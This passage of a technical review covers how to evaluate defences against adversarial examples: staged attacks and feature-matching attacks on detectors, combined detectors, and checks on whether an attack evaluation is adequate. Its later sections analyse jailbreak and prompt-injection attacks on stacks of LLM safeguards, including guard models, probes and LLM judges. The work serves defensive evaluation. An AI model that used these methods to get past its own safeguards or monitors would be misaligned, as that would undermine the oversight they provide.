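An attacker can also fool the classifier first and then the detector, as in selective steps, but with a more carefully chosen loss for each stage. That choice matters a lot against the defence in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019), which adversarially trains one detector per class. The "cat" detector, for example, is trained to accept ordinary cat images and reject images of other classes, including those that PGD has altered to raise its score.

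This training attack ignores the classifier. A real attacker would also have to make the classifier output "cat", which leaves fewer images to choose from. If $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $L_k$ is the loss of the detector for class $k$ on an image from another class, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S,\; f(x+\delta)=k} L_k(x+\delta) \;\leq\; \max_{\delta\in S} L_k(x+\delta).$$

A detector that withstands the best possible attack on it alone will therefore also withstand a joint attack. Yin and colleagues describe this as a performance guarantee, but it depends on PGD finding the maximum on the right, and nobody has proved that it does.

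They evaluated the defence carefully. Their first joint attack treated "detected" as an extra class, an approach that had worked on earlier detectors. It got stuck, with the highest wrong-class logit repeatedly changing sign while the detectors' scores stayed very low. They then switched to a staged objective, which the attack maximises:

$$\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y} z(x')_i - z(x')_y & \text{while } f(x') = y,\\ \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{once the label is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

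Here $h_i$ is the detector's score for class $i$, and a low score means rejection. This attack avoided the earlier problem, but, as explained in the previous section, its second stage can reward changes to the score of a detector that does not affect the outcome.

Tramèr and colleagues considered a simple repair, which was to raise the score of the detector for whichever wrong class the classifier currently outputs. But suppose the attack changes a cat's label to "truck" and spends 30 steps raising the "truck" detector's score, and then the label slips to "ship". The work on the "truck" detector no longer helps. They therefore fixed the target class $t$ in advance and split the attack into two stages. The first raises the target's lead in the classifier,

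$$m_t(x') = z(x')_t - \max_{i\neq t} z(x')_i,$$

until it reaches a small positive number $\kappa$. The second raises $h_t(x')$, the score of the target's own detector, and the attack returns to the first stage if the lead falls below $\kappa$. The slight lead keeps the first steps against the detector from immediately losing the label. The attack doesn't raise the classifier's confidence any further, because the defence never checks it. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. This is the attack that lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a budget of 8/255.

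For the version without a separate classifier, the attack uses the detectors' scores to measure the lead instead, as $h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x')$. It first raises the target's detector score above all the others, then keeps raising it. The drop from 55% to 37% left this version less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

The corrected objective's value can drop sharply between stages. If $\kappa$ is 1 and the target detector's score starts at −20, the objective falls from about 1 to −20 just as the attack makes progress. The drop doesn't affect ordinary PGD, which uses only the gradient, but APGD and Square Attack compare values and could reject the better image. Adding a large constant to the detector's score would fix this.

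Some robustness remained in both versions, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that much stronger attacks were unlikely. The detectors are ordinary networks with no obvious cause of gradient masking. When Yin and colleagues altered an image to raise a detector's score, with no limit on the change, the result looked like an image of that detector's class, as it does for other robust networks. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Together, these findings are much better evidence of robustness than one failed attack, though they are not proof. Tramèr and colleagues also suggested improving the defence by training the correct class's detector to keep accepting an attacked image, because the existing training only teaches the other detectors to reject it.

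### Feature matching

Feature matching, which also broke the deep Bayes classifier, replaces both conditions with one goal. The attacker brings the features $\phi(x')$ at a chosen layer close to $\phi(x_t)$, the features of a real image from another class that already meets both conditions. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method worked on four well-known image networks. It comes from Sabour and colleagues. When they converted the altered images' features back into pictures, the results resembled the imitated image instead of the original.

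The method works on many detectors because they compute their score only from a network's features, so the score has the form $D(x) = S(\phi(x))$ for some function $S$. If $\phi(x') = \phi(x_t)$, then $D(x') = D(x_t)$ whatever $S$ is. The label and any other number that the defence computes from those features will also match. The attacker doesn't need the gradient of $S$, so the method works even if $S$ has many terms or can't be differentiated.

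Attackers rarely achieve an exact match, but they may not need one. If the score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between features, then

$$|D(x') - D(x_t)| \;\leq\; K\,\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\rVert_2.$$

The altered image passes if $x_t$ scores below the detector's threshold by more than the right-hand side. Attackers should therefore imitate images that score well below the threshold, and try several of them.

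An attacker who matches features also has to choose a layer. CIFAR-10 classifiers have only ten logits to match, but a detector that uses earlier layers may still pick up a difference. Matching an early layer also matches everything computed from it, but early layers usually have far more values to match. Some detectors use information that no layer of the classifier determines. The steganalysis detector works directly from pixels, so matching the classifier's features doesn't help against it. The detector in "The Odds are Odd" runs the network on noisy copies of the image, so the attack had to average the matching objective over noise to evade it completely.

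A feature-matching attack can be weak if it targets a layer that is difficult to change, as in a test of another detector. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proposes a defence that compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The paper's attack tried to match the first-layer features of an image from another class, choosing the one that was already closest at that layer. It succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and on 70% of street-number photographs at 0.1. First-layer features are close to the pixels, so a small change to the image can alter them only slightly. The 19.6% is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker could have tried later layers and other target images.

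### Feature matching on adversarially trained networks

Feature matching should be harder against an adversarially trained classifier. If two images have exactly the same features, the rest of the network must give them the same label, so an input that exactly matches the features of an image from another class is misclassified. If adversarial training has eliminated all misclassifications within the perturbation budget, no such match is possible within that budget.

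Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested how closely they could match an image's features to a target image's at the last layer before the logits. With an ordinary network, they could get close while hardly changing the image. With an adversarially trained one, they got close only when they allowed a much larger change than the budget used in training. When they removed the limit, the matched image came to look like the target.

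A joint attack may still be possible when feature matching fails. The attacker needs a wrong label and a normal detector score, and many sets of features may give both. Feature matching requires one particular set, and can use up the perturbation budget on features that affect neither the label nor the score. A staged objective with a fixed target is less restrictive, so it is a sensible next attempt on a robust network.

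Yun and colleagues combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier and measured 93.3% to 93.6% accuracy against an attack that used the weighted sum. They counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, which raises the figure somewhat, but it is still surprisingly high compared with roughly 71% for the best adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests. The detector probably helps, but Yun and colleagues tried only three weights, and they say that restarts and stronger optimisation remain to be tested.

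### Detectors trained against joint attacks

Designers have responded to these attacks by training defences on them. Lapid and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and trained a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. At first, their detectors caught ordinary PGD almost perfectly, but orthogonal attacks with a budget of 16/255 succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time on both a street-number dataset and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, at a 5% false positive rate. After 20 epochs of training the detectors on fresh orthogonal attacks, average success fell to 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets.

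These results are almost certainly too good. Lapid and colleagues' attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. Success rates reached 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the higher rates at small budgets. A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. The attack at 16/255 must have missed adversarial examples that attacks with smaller budgets found. At the very least, Lapid and colleagues should have counted an image as broken at 16/255 if an attack with a smaller budget had broken it.

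They also noticed that the attacker's loss now levelled off after a few steps, at far higher values than before, and interpreted this as robustness. Gradient masking could produce the same curve. An evaluator could check for it by starting the large-budget attack from the successful small-budget images. Feature matching would be less convenient here because the detector is a separate network, so the attacker would have to match features in both networks and add the two distances together.

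Results from late 2026 are more modest and easier to believe. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a copy of the classifier to recover the true label of attacked images. This copy, the verifier, rejects an image if it assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false positive rate of about 5.5%, the verifier accepted 57% of the images that had fooled the classifier. Four simpler detectors accepted between 98% and 100% when the attack targeted each of them directly. In a separate test, the verifier accepted 99.8% without training on joint attacks and 53.8% with it.

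Their training attack also shows the risk of adding loss terms. Its loss had terms for a wrong label, an error by the verifier, and internal activations that resembled the target class. When they removed the activation term, the share of attacks that passed fell from 57% to 51%, though the verifier became less accurate on clean images. The activation term may have drawn the training attack away from changes that fooled the verifier.

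Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with PGD, APGD and a version of AutoAttack followed by PGD, and all three gave results between 57.1% and 57.5%. These attacks are similar, so their agreement adds little evidence. The paper reports no selective or orthogonal steps, and a different objective might get more images past the verifier. Their earlier paper, *GraphRectify* (2026), likewise tests its detectors with four attacks that all combine a classification loss with a detector term.

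On CIFAR-10, 95.6% of the successful images from an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 already passed the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to generalise to another kind of change, but the budget was also larger than 1.74, the $\ell_2$ distance that results from changing every value by 8/255. On STL-10, whose images are larger, the same change per value gives a distance of about 5.2 at full size, and only 37.6% of the $\ell_2$ attacks passed. Some of the difference between the norms may therefore come from budget size.

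## Testing the parts does not measure the whole

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences can add up to a strong one. The idea is attractive because an attack that gets past one defence might fail against another. They studied three combinations for image classifiers:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the class probabilities differ too much between any two versions. Fewer colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.
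- The specialists+1 ensemble has one network that knows all the classes and a set of specialists that each know only some of them. Disagreement between the networks is a sign of an attack.
- The last combination joins three detectors from separate research groups, who had not planned for them to work together. It rejects an image if any of the three detectors does.

Feature squeezing distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 99.74% accuracy in its designers' tests, but those attacks were not adapted to the defence. He et al. drew 100 random test images from each dataset and excluded any that the model already misclassified. They then ran adaptive attacks based on CW and compared how much each defence forced the attacker to change an image.

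The attacks got past all three combinations. Against feature squeezing they succeeded on every image, with these average $\ell_2$ distances:

| Defence | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full feature squeezing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On digits, fooling the combination required a 23% larger change than fooling its strongest component. On photographs, it required a smaller change than fooling colour reduction alone. This is odd because an adversarial image that passes the full detector has similar class probabilities with and without colour reduction, so it will usually fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, which made colour reduction look stronger than the combination. That attack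 followed gradients that ignored the colour reduction, and relied on some of the resulting images still fooling the classifier afterwards.

Fooling the specialists+1 ensemble on digits required an average change of 2.50, 81% more than fooling an ordinary classifier. Some of this increase may be because the attack aimed for a random target class, which is usually harder than causing any error. Together, the three detectors raised the average change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, little more than the strongest of them required by itself.

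To find out why the detectors added so little to each other, He and colleagues built attacks against each one separately and tried the results on the other two. The pixel detector works on the image itself, the feature detector on the classifier's inner layers, and the density detector on how close an image's final features lie to those of ordinary images. The table shows how often each attack fooled each detector:

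| Attack built against | Pixel detector | Feature detector | Density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Feature detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector caught only 4% to 8% of the attacks on the other two detectors, so it added almost nothing to them. Attacks also seem to have carried over between EMPIR's three networks. But transfer is only part of the explanation, because attacks on the density detector rarely fooled the other two detectors. In a test using only those attacks, the combination would have stopped at least 82% of them, yet an attack designed for all three detectors still succeeded with a small change.

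Later work on image detectors had the same difficulty. *Unity is strength* (2021) combined detectors because they caught different sets of adversarial examples, but left adaptive attacks for future work. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) tested a combination of four detectors against adaptive attacks, at about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The combination had an AUC of 0.546, better than the best single detector's 0.362 but only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

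### How often two layers miss the same input

Developers of language models also stack safeguards. The usual argument, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes for AI safety in general, is that stacking several techniques can make failure far less likely if each is meant to be sufficient by itself. For example, if three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of attacks will get past all three.

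For two layers that receive the same inputs, there is an exact formula. If the layers miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events. Suppose each layer misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and both layers miss 4% of attacks. The square-root term is 0.16, so a $\rho$ of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points and raises the joint miss rate to 12%. When $\rho$ is 1, the joint miss rate is 20%, because the second layer catches no attacks that the first misses.

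A low correlation doesn't guarantee that the second layer is useful. Suppose one layer misses 5% of attacks and a weaker one misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The weaker layer adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.23, the highest possible value for those two miss rates. Evaluators should therefore report the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

Layers can also miss the same attacks without having a flaw in common, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose two layers catch every attack in the easier half of a test set and each misses 40% of the harder half, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 20% of the whole set, and 8% of attacks get past both, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent over the whole set.

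Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out miss the same action. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both judges would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

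A layer of fixed text-matching rules combined better with the judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one judge both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Even so, testing the rules alone was a poor guide to their value in the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

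Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that near-independence on such data does not protect against someone who looks for the shared misses. The rules and judges were also less independent on another team's collection of risky commands, about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

### Why the same components can make a weak or a strong stack

An adaptive attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard, so tests of separate safeguards don't use the same inputs and the formula doesn't apply to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

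| Quantity | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each |
| Shared inputs | Whether the safeguards miss the same prompt |
| Whole-stack residual | How often an attack on the assembled system succeeds |

Suppose an attacker who targets safeguards A and B separately can get the same 80 of 100 harmful requests past each. Each safeguard might still catch every prompt written for the other, in which case no tested prompt gets past both. An attacker who targets the two together might then find suitable prompts for 60 of the requests, or for none, and we can't tell which from the separate tests.

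Some safeguards also change the prompt or its surrounding instructions, so the next safeguard receives different input from what it received when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper said that defences failed on the same inputs when it had measured only shared behaviours.

### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed then measured all three quantities on one stack. It had two filters that check prompt text, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, and two probes that read the protected model's internal activations. It also had an added instruction that encourages refusal and a step that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt. They used 100 harmful requests and ran most attacks three times from different random starting points.

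With no safeguards on the model, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. This figure is the baseline for any correlation between two safeguards, because repeated runs of the same attack correlate that much even when there is no safeguard to defeat.

Leaving out the guard model, the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the baseline, so these correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, while the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Differences in how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards were not independent, but there was no evidence that any two types were an especially bad match.

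The test on shared inputs was also misleading in another way. On 800 prompts, one filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. Such a correlation would normally mean that they had identical weaknesses. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged for at least 770 of the 800 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they had also run the unprotected model on the same prompts, a check that takes little effort for anyone testing a stack.

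The ranking of the safeguards depended on the attack. Under the larger of two automated searches, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%, and the added instruction made no difference. A different kind of search tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, yet attack success against the guard model rose to 19%. It fell for all the other safeguards, as one would expect with fewer prompts. The added instruction now had the lowest attack success, 7%, compared with 22% for the unprotected model.

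To estimate the strength of a stack from its parts, an evaluator can count the requests on which every separate attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with direct attacks on the assembled stack:

| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Attack on the whole stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
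| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

The estimate made the six-layer stack look ten points stronger than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks may explain much of the difference. Consider two runs against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.62 between them. By the formula, both runs succeed on

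$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

of the requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore give an estimate of 67%, even though an attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time. This is almost exactly the result for the two probes, neither of which blocked any of the prompts that this attack produced. Each separate attack misses some requests by bad luck, and the estimate treats a request as safe if even one attack missed it. With six safeguards there are more chances for this to happen. Evaluators could reduce the error by attacking each safeguard several times and counting a request as broken if any run succeeded.

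The full stack's 2% result leaves little room for a difference from the estimate, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works. The 2% also comes from the kind of search that the guard model handled well. The guard alone let through 19% under the other search, so the seven-layer stack may be considerably weaker than the 2% result suggests.

Interactions between safeguards better explain the results on harmless prompts, which involved no attack. Combining the separate test results would have underestimated how often the assembled stack refused these prompts. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts led to a refusal with at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and the unprotected model refused 8. On 400 other harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly,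 the estimate from the separate tests was 90%, but the assembled stack refused 99.5%.

The tests used only 100 harmful requests and two open-weight models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. The figures above are for Vicuna-7B, the less cautious model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded on only about 15 requests, too few to compare the pairs, and the correlation between two runs without safeguards varied from 0.17 to 0.50. The estimate for the six-layer stack was again too low, at 1.3% compared with 6.3% for the direct attack. Such estimates may therefore be too low more generally, but there is no reason to expect the same values on current models.

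### Fixed attacks and attacks on the whole stack

Stacks do much better against attackers who don't adapt. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Their most secure recommended combination cut the success rates of five representative attacks by an average of 97.4%, compared with 79.9% for the best single defence. This is good evidence that layers help against known attacks. However, Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed ones that target particular defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 language-model defences one at a time, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and argued that stacking more detectors would not solve the problem.

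The most direct comparison comes from tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during its work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, built 65 stacks from 13 defences and ran the same fixed attacks against all of them. For three of the stacks, they also designed attacks with knowledge of the defences and their order, and replayed those attacks on an agent with no defence:

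| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | – | – |
| Text markers and limited tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Action checks and text cleaning | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Four layers | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

All three stacks looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, but tailored attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. The stacks still helped, since every tailored attack set succeeded more often against the undefended agent. The table is not enough to rank the stacks, because the attack sets differed in strength and, with only 100 tailored attacks per stack, the difference between 8% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The four-layer stack showed no clear security advantage to make up for completing so few tasks.

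The 0.0% for the four-layer stack is especially hard to interpret, because an agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse. Under the fixed attacks, this agent never called a tool that could change anything, such as one that sends a message or edits a file. Under the tailored attacks, 39% of runs included either such a call or a successful attack. The two sets of tests may therefore differ in more than attack design. For instance, the tailored attacks may have involved tasks the agent could still carry out.

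The four-layer stack failed to complete 38 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues also examined these failures, and traced 30 to interactions between defences and only six to a single defence, with two unclear. In a related test of two defences, one added characters to text to mark it as untrusted. It also added them to a file's identification number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Each defence can work as intended in its own test and still cause this kind of failure in a stack.

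One repair to the four-layer stack kept a record, after cleaning, of where each piece of text had come from. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. But in 12.5% of attacked runs, up from none, the agent used tools that could change something. The repaired stack gives an attacker more to exploit, so the results of tailored attacks on the original don't apply to it, and an evaluator would have to attack it again.

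## Judging whether an evaluation is adequate

If a paper reports that a complex defence keeps 60% accuracy under attack, a reviewer has to decide whether the defence is robust or the attack was weak, usually without time to build a new attack. The published results are often enough to tell whether the figure is believable.

Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. They warn against using it as a pass mark, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not.

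### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above chance at a budget that can erase the image | The attack misses adversarial examples that must exist | The error-correcting ensemble kept almost 40% at a budget of 0.5 |
| An attack with no limit sometimes fails | The optimiser gets stuck, or the objective is wrong | The original attack on the speech-recognition detector |
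| A larger budget makes the attack less successful | The attack misses examples that it found at a smaller budget | Detectors trained on orthogonal attacks |
| An adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence | The adaptation does not work | Mixup Inference kept about 57% and 63% |
| Random noise or a gradient-free search beats gradients | Gradient masking | One CIFAR-10 network kept 20% under Square Attack and 32% under the best gradient attack |
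| Two nearly identical attacks give very different results | A bug or numerical problem in one of them | Attacks with a missing sign step succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another |

A perfect attack would never do worse as the perturbation budget grew, and it would always succeed with an unlimited budget. If an evaluation's results don't fit this pattern, the attack failed at some budget. It may still have worked at 8/255, since an attack can do well near the original image and get stuck further away. But the designers should explain the failure before anyone relies on the robustness figure they report.

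Many papers end their accuracy curve at the usual budget, so a reviewer should ask for one that extends to larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. For handwritten digits, the median $\ell_2$ distance to the most similar image of another class is less than 9, so no defence can correctly claim that attacks need a larger median change. An attack with no limit on the size of its change should reach a 100% success rate, so the useful result is how large a change it needed.

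An attacker who knows about the defence usually does much better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives a recent example from attacks on the web-shop pages that AI agents read. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. If an adaptive attack does hardly any better than one that ignores the defence, it probably doesn't deal with the defence properly. An ordinary adversarially trained network is an exception, because it has no extra parts for the attacker to adapt to.

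Reviewers should compare gradient attacks with gradient-free ones image by image. The gradient-free attack should break very few images that the gradient attack misses, and a worse average result does not guarantee this. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack needs improving. Finding nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial examples can fill a tiny share of the range of allowed changes.

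### Checks that make a figure more believable

For a handful of images, the designers should plot each term of the attack objective separately, because a plot of the sum would hide problems. They should also plot the label and the detector's decision at every step. If the classifier loss keeps falling long after the label has changed, while the detector's score stays above its threshold, this suggests perturbation waste. If the loss and the score keep rising and falling in turn, the terms may conflict or the steps may be too large.

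To check convergence, the designers can double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps if each step changes a colour value by one level. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well in the past.

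Results from several attacks should be combined image by image. If $a$ ranges over the attacks and $x_i$ over $N$ test images with true labels $y_i$, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the defence is still right and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Separately they leave 50% and 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%.

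If the defence uses randomness, the designers should first choose the most effective attacked version of each image and then test it on fresh random draws, so that running several attacks doesn't give the attacker extra tries. They should also run the unattacked images through the defence many times.

If a defence includes a detector, its designers should also report how many clean images it both accepts and labels correctly at the threshold used to measure robust accuracy. Robust accuracy normally counts a rejected attack as a success, so a detector that rejects every input would score 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, so that readers don't have to rely on the threshold the designers chose.

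### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned some of these warning signs into six automatic checks:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Approximate the step that causes the problem |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
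| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, failed image | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified copy but not the real defence | Include the missing parts |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

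The PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries had a bug called silent success, which made it return the last image even if an earlier one had worked. This bug matters most when an attack moves in and out of the region where it succeeds, as it can when it takes selective steps.

They then tested seven published defences on 100 images each and repaired the attacks that the indicators had flagged:

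| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% |
| One check from "A New Defense Against Adversarial Images" | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 3% |

At least one indicator triggered for every original attack, and none triggered for PGD on an undefended or adversarially trained network. For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators were still active after the repair, which correctly suggested that 9% was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced both versions they tested to below 1%.

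This is a fairly easy test, because Pintor and colleagues picked defences with known mistakes. They also tested six well-regarded robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

Later evidence supports that conclusion for only some of the models. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) ran a much wider search for attacks on what appear to be four of the same models. For three adversarially trained networks, accuracy differed from AutoAttack's result by at most 0.03 percentage points. For the fourth, which rejects images when it is not confident, accuracy fell from 77.64% to 26.87%. The indicator was right about this model with a detector but probably gave a false alarm for the other three at the usual budget, so a reviewer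 should treat it as a reason to investigate.

### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators look for known ways in which an attack can fail. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead plant adversarial examples in a modified defence and check whether the attack finds them. The test works as follows for each clean image:

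1. Draw random images well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one on its boundary.
2. Run them all through the defence's network, up to the last layer before the logits.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the clean image and the inner images belong to one class and the boundary images to the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
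5. Run the original attack on this modified network.

Every boundary image is now an adversarial example for the clean image. If an attack can't find one here, it can't be trusted on the original defence. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's, because extreme logits often make attacks fail.

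A random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps can measure how hard the test is. If the random search succeeds almost as often as the attack, passing the test is only weak evidence that the evaluation is adequate. The recommended procedure is to start with a hard version of the test, make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then compare the attack's success rate with that of random search.

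A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted images must also pass the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores it could still succeed. In the inverted version, the planted images are ones the detector rejects, and the attack must find those. An attack must pass both versions to show that it can change the detector's decision in either direction.

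The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Two of the 13 had not been broken before, and the test led to a break of each:

- One had reported 60.15% accuracy, but its attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The attack code had let some of the network's internal averages keep changing while the attack ran. Freezing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and reduced accuracy to 1% or less.
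- The other was a detector with a reported accuracy of 99%. Its attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it ignored the detector. A new attack combined a classification loss with feature matching. It scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

The second case is useful for judging attacks that use a weighted sum of losses. If such an attack reliably finds planted examples in both versions of the test, its failure on the real defence is stronger evidence that the defence is robust.

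The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The other was the evaluation of EMPIR, a defence in which three networks vote. The attack pushed each image away from the label the defence had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The test did not reveal this bug because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly, which makes the two labels the same.

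Stronger attacks that broke the defences still failed the test in four of the 13 cases. Those attacks may have had room for improvement, or the test may have been harder to beat than the real defence, so the test's false alarm rate is unclear. The defences still count as broken, because a successful adversarial example needs no further support.

The test also needs a last layer that the evaluator can replace. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to the error-correcting ensemble and to Max-Mahalanobis training, but say it may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on the likelihoods of a generative model. The deep Bayes classifier would be one of these, so its designers would have needed to build their own version of the test.

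### When to stop

Someone who disputes a defence's published accuracy under attack can stop testing attacks once one brings accuracy clearly below that figure. The defence's designers have a harder task because they need a reason to think that no other attack would do much better than those they tried.

Tramèr and colleagues had to judge whether they had adequately evaluated the defence with one adversarially trained detector per class. Their best attacks left it with 11% and 37% accuracy. They thought accuracy was unlikely to fall much further because the defence and their attack were both simple, the detectors behaved in interpretable ways, and more steps and restarts hardly changed the result.

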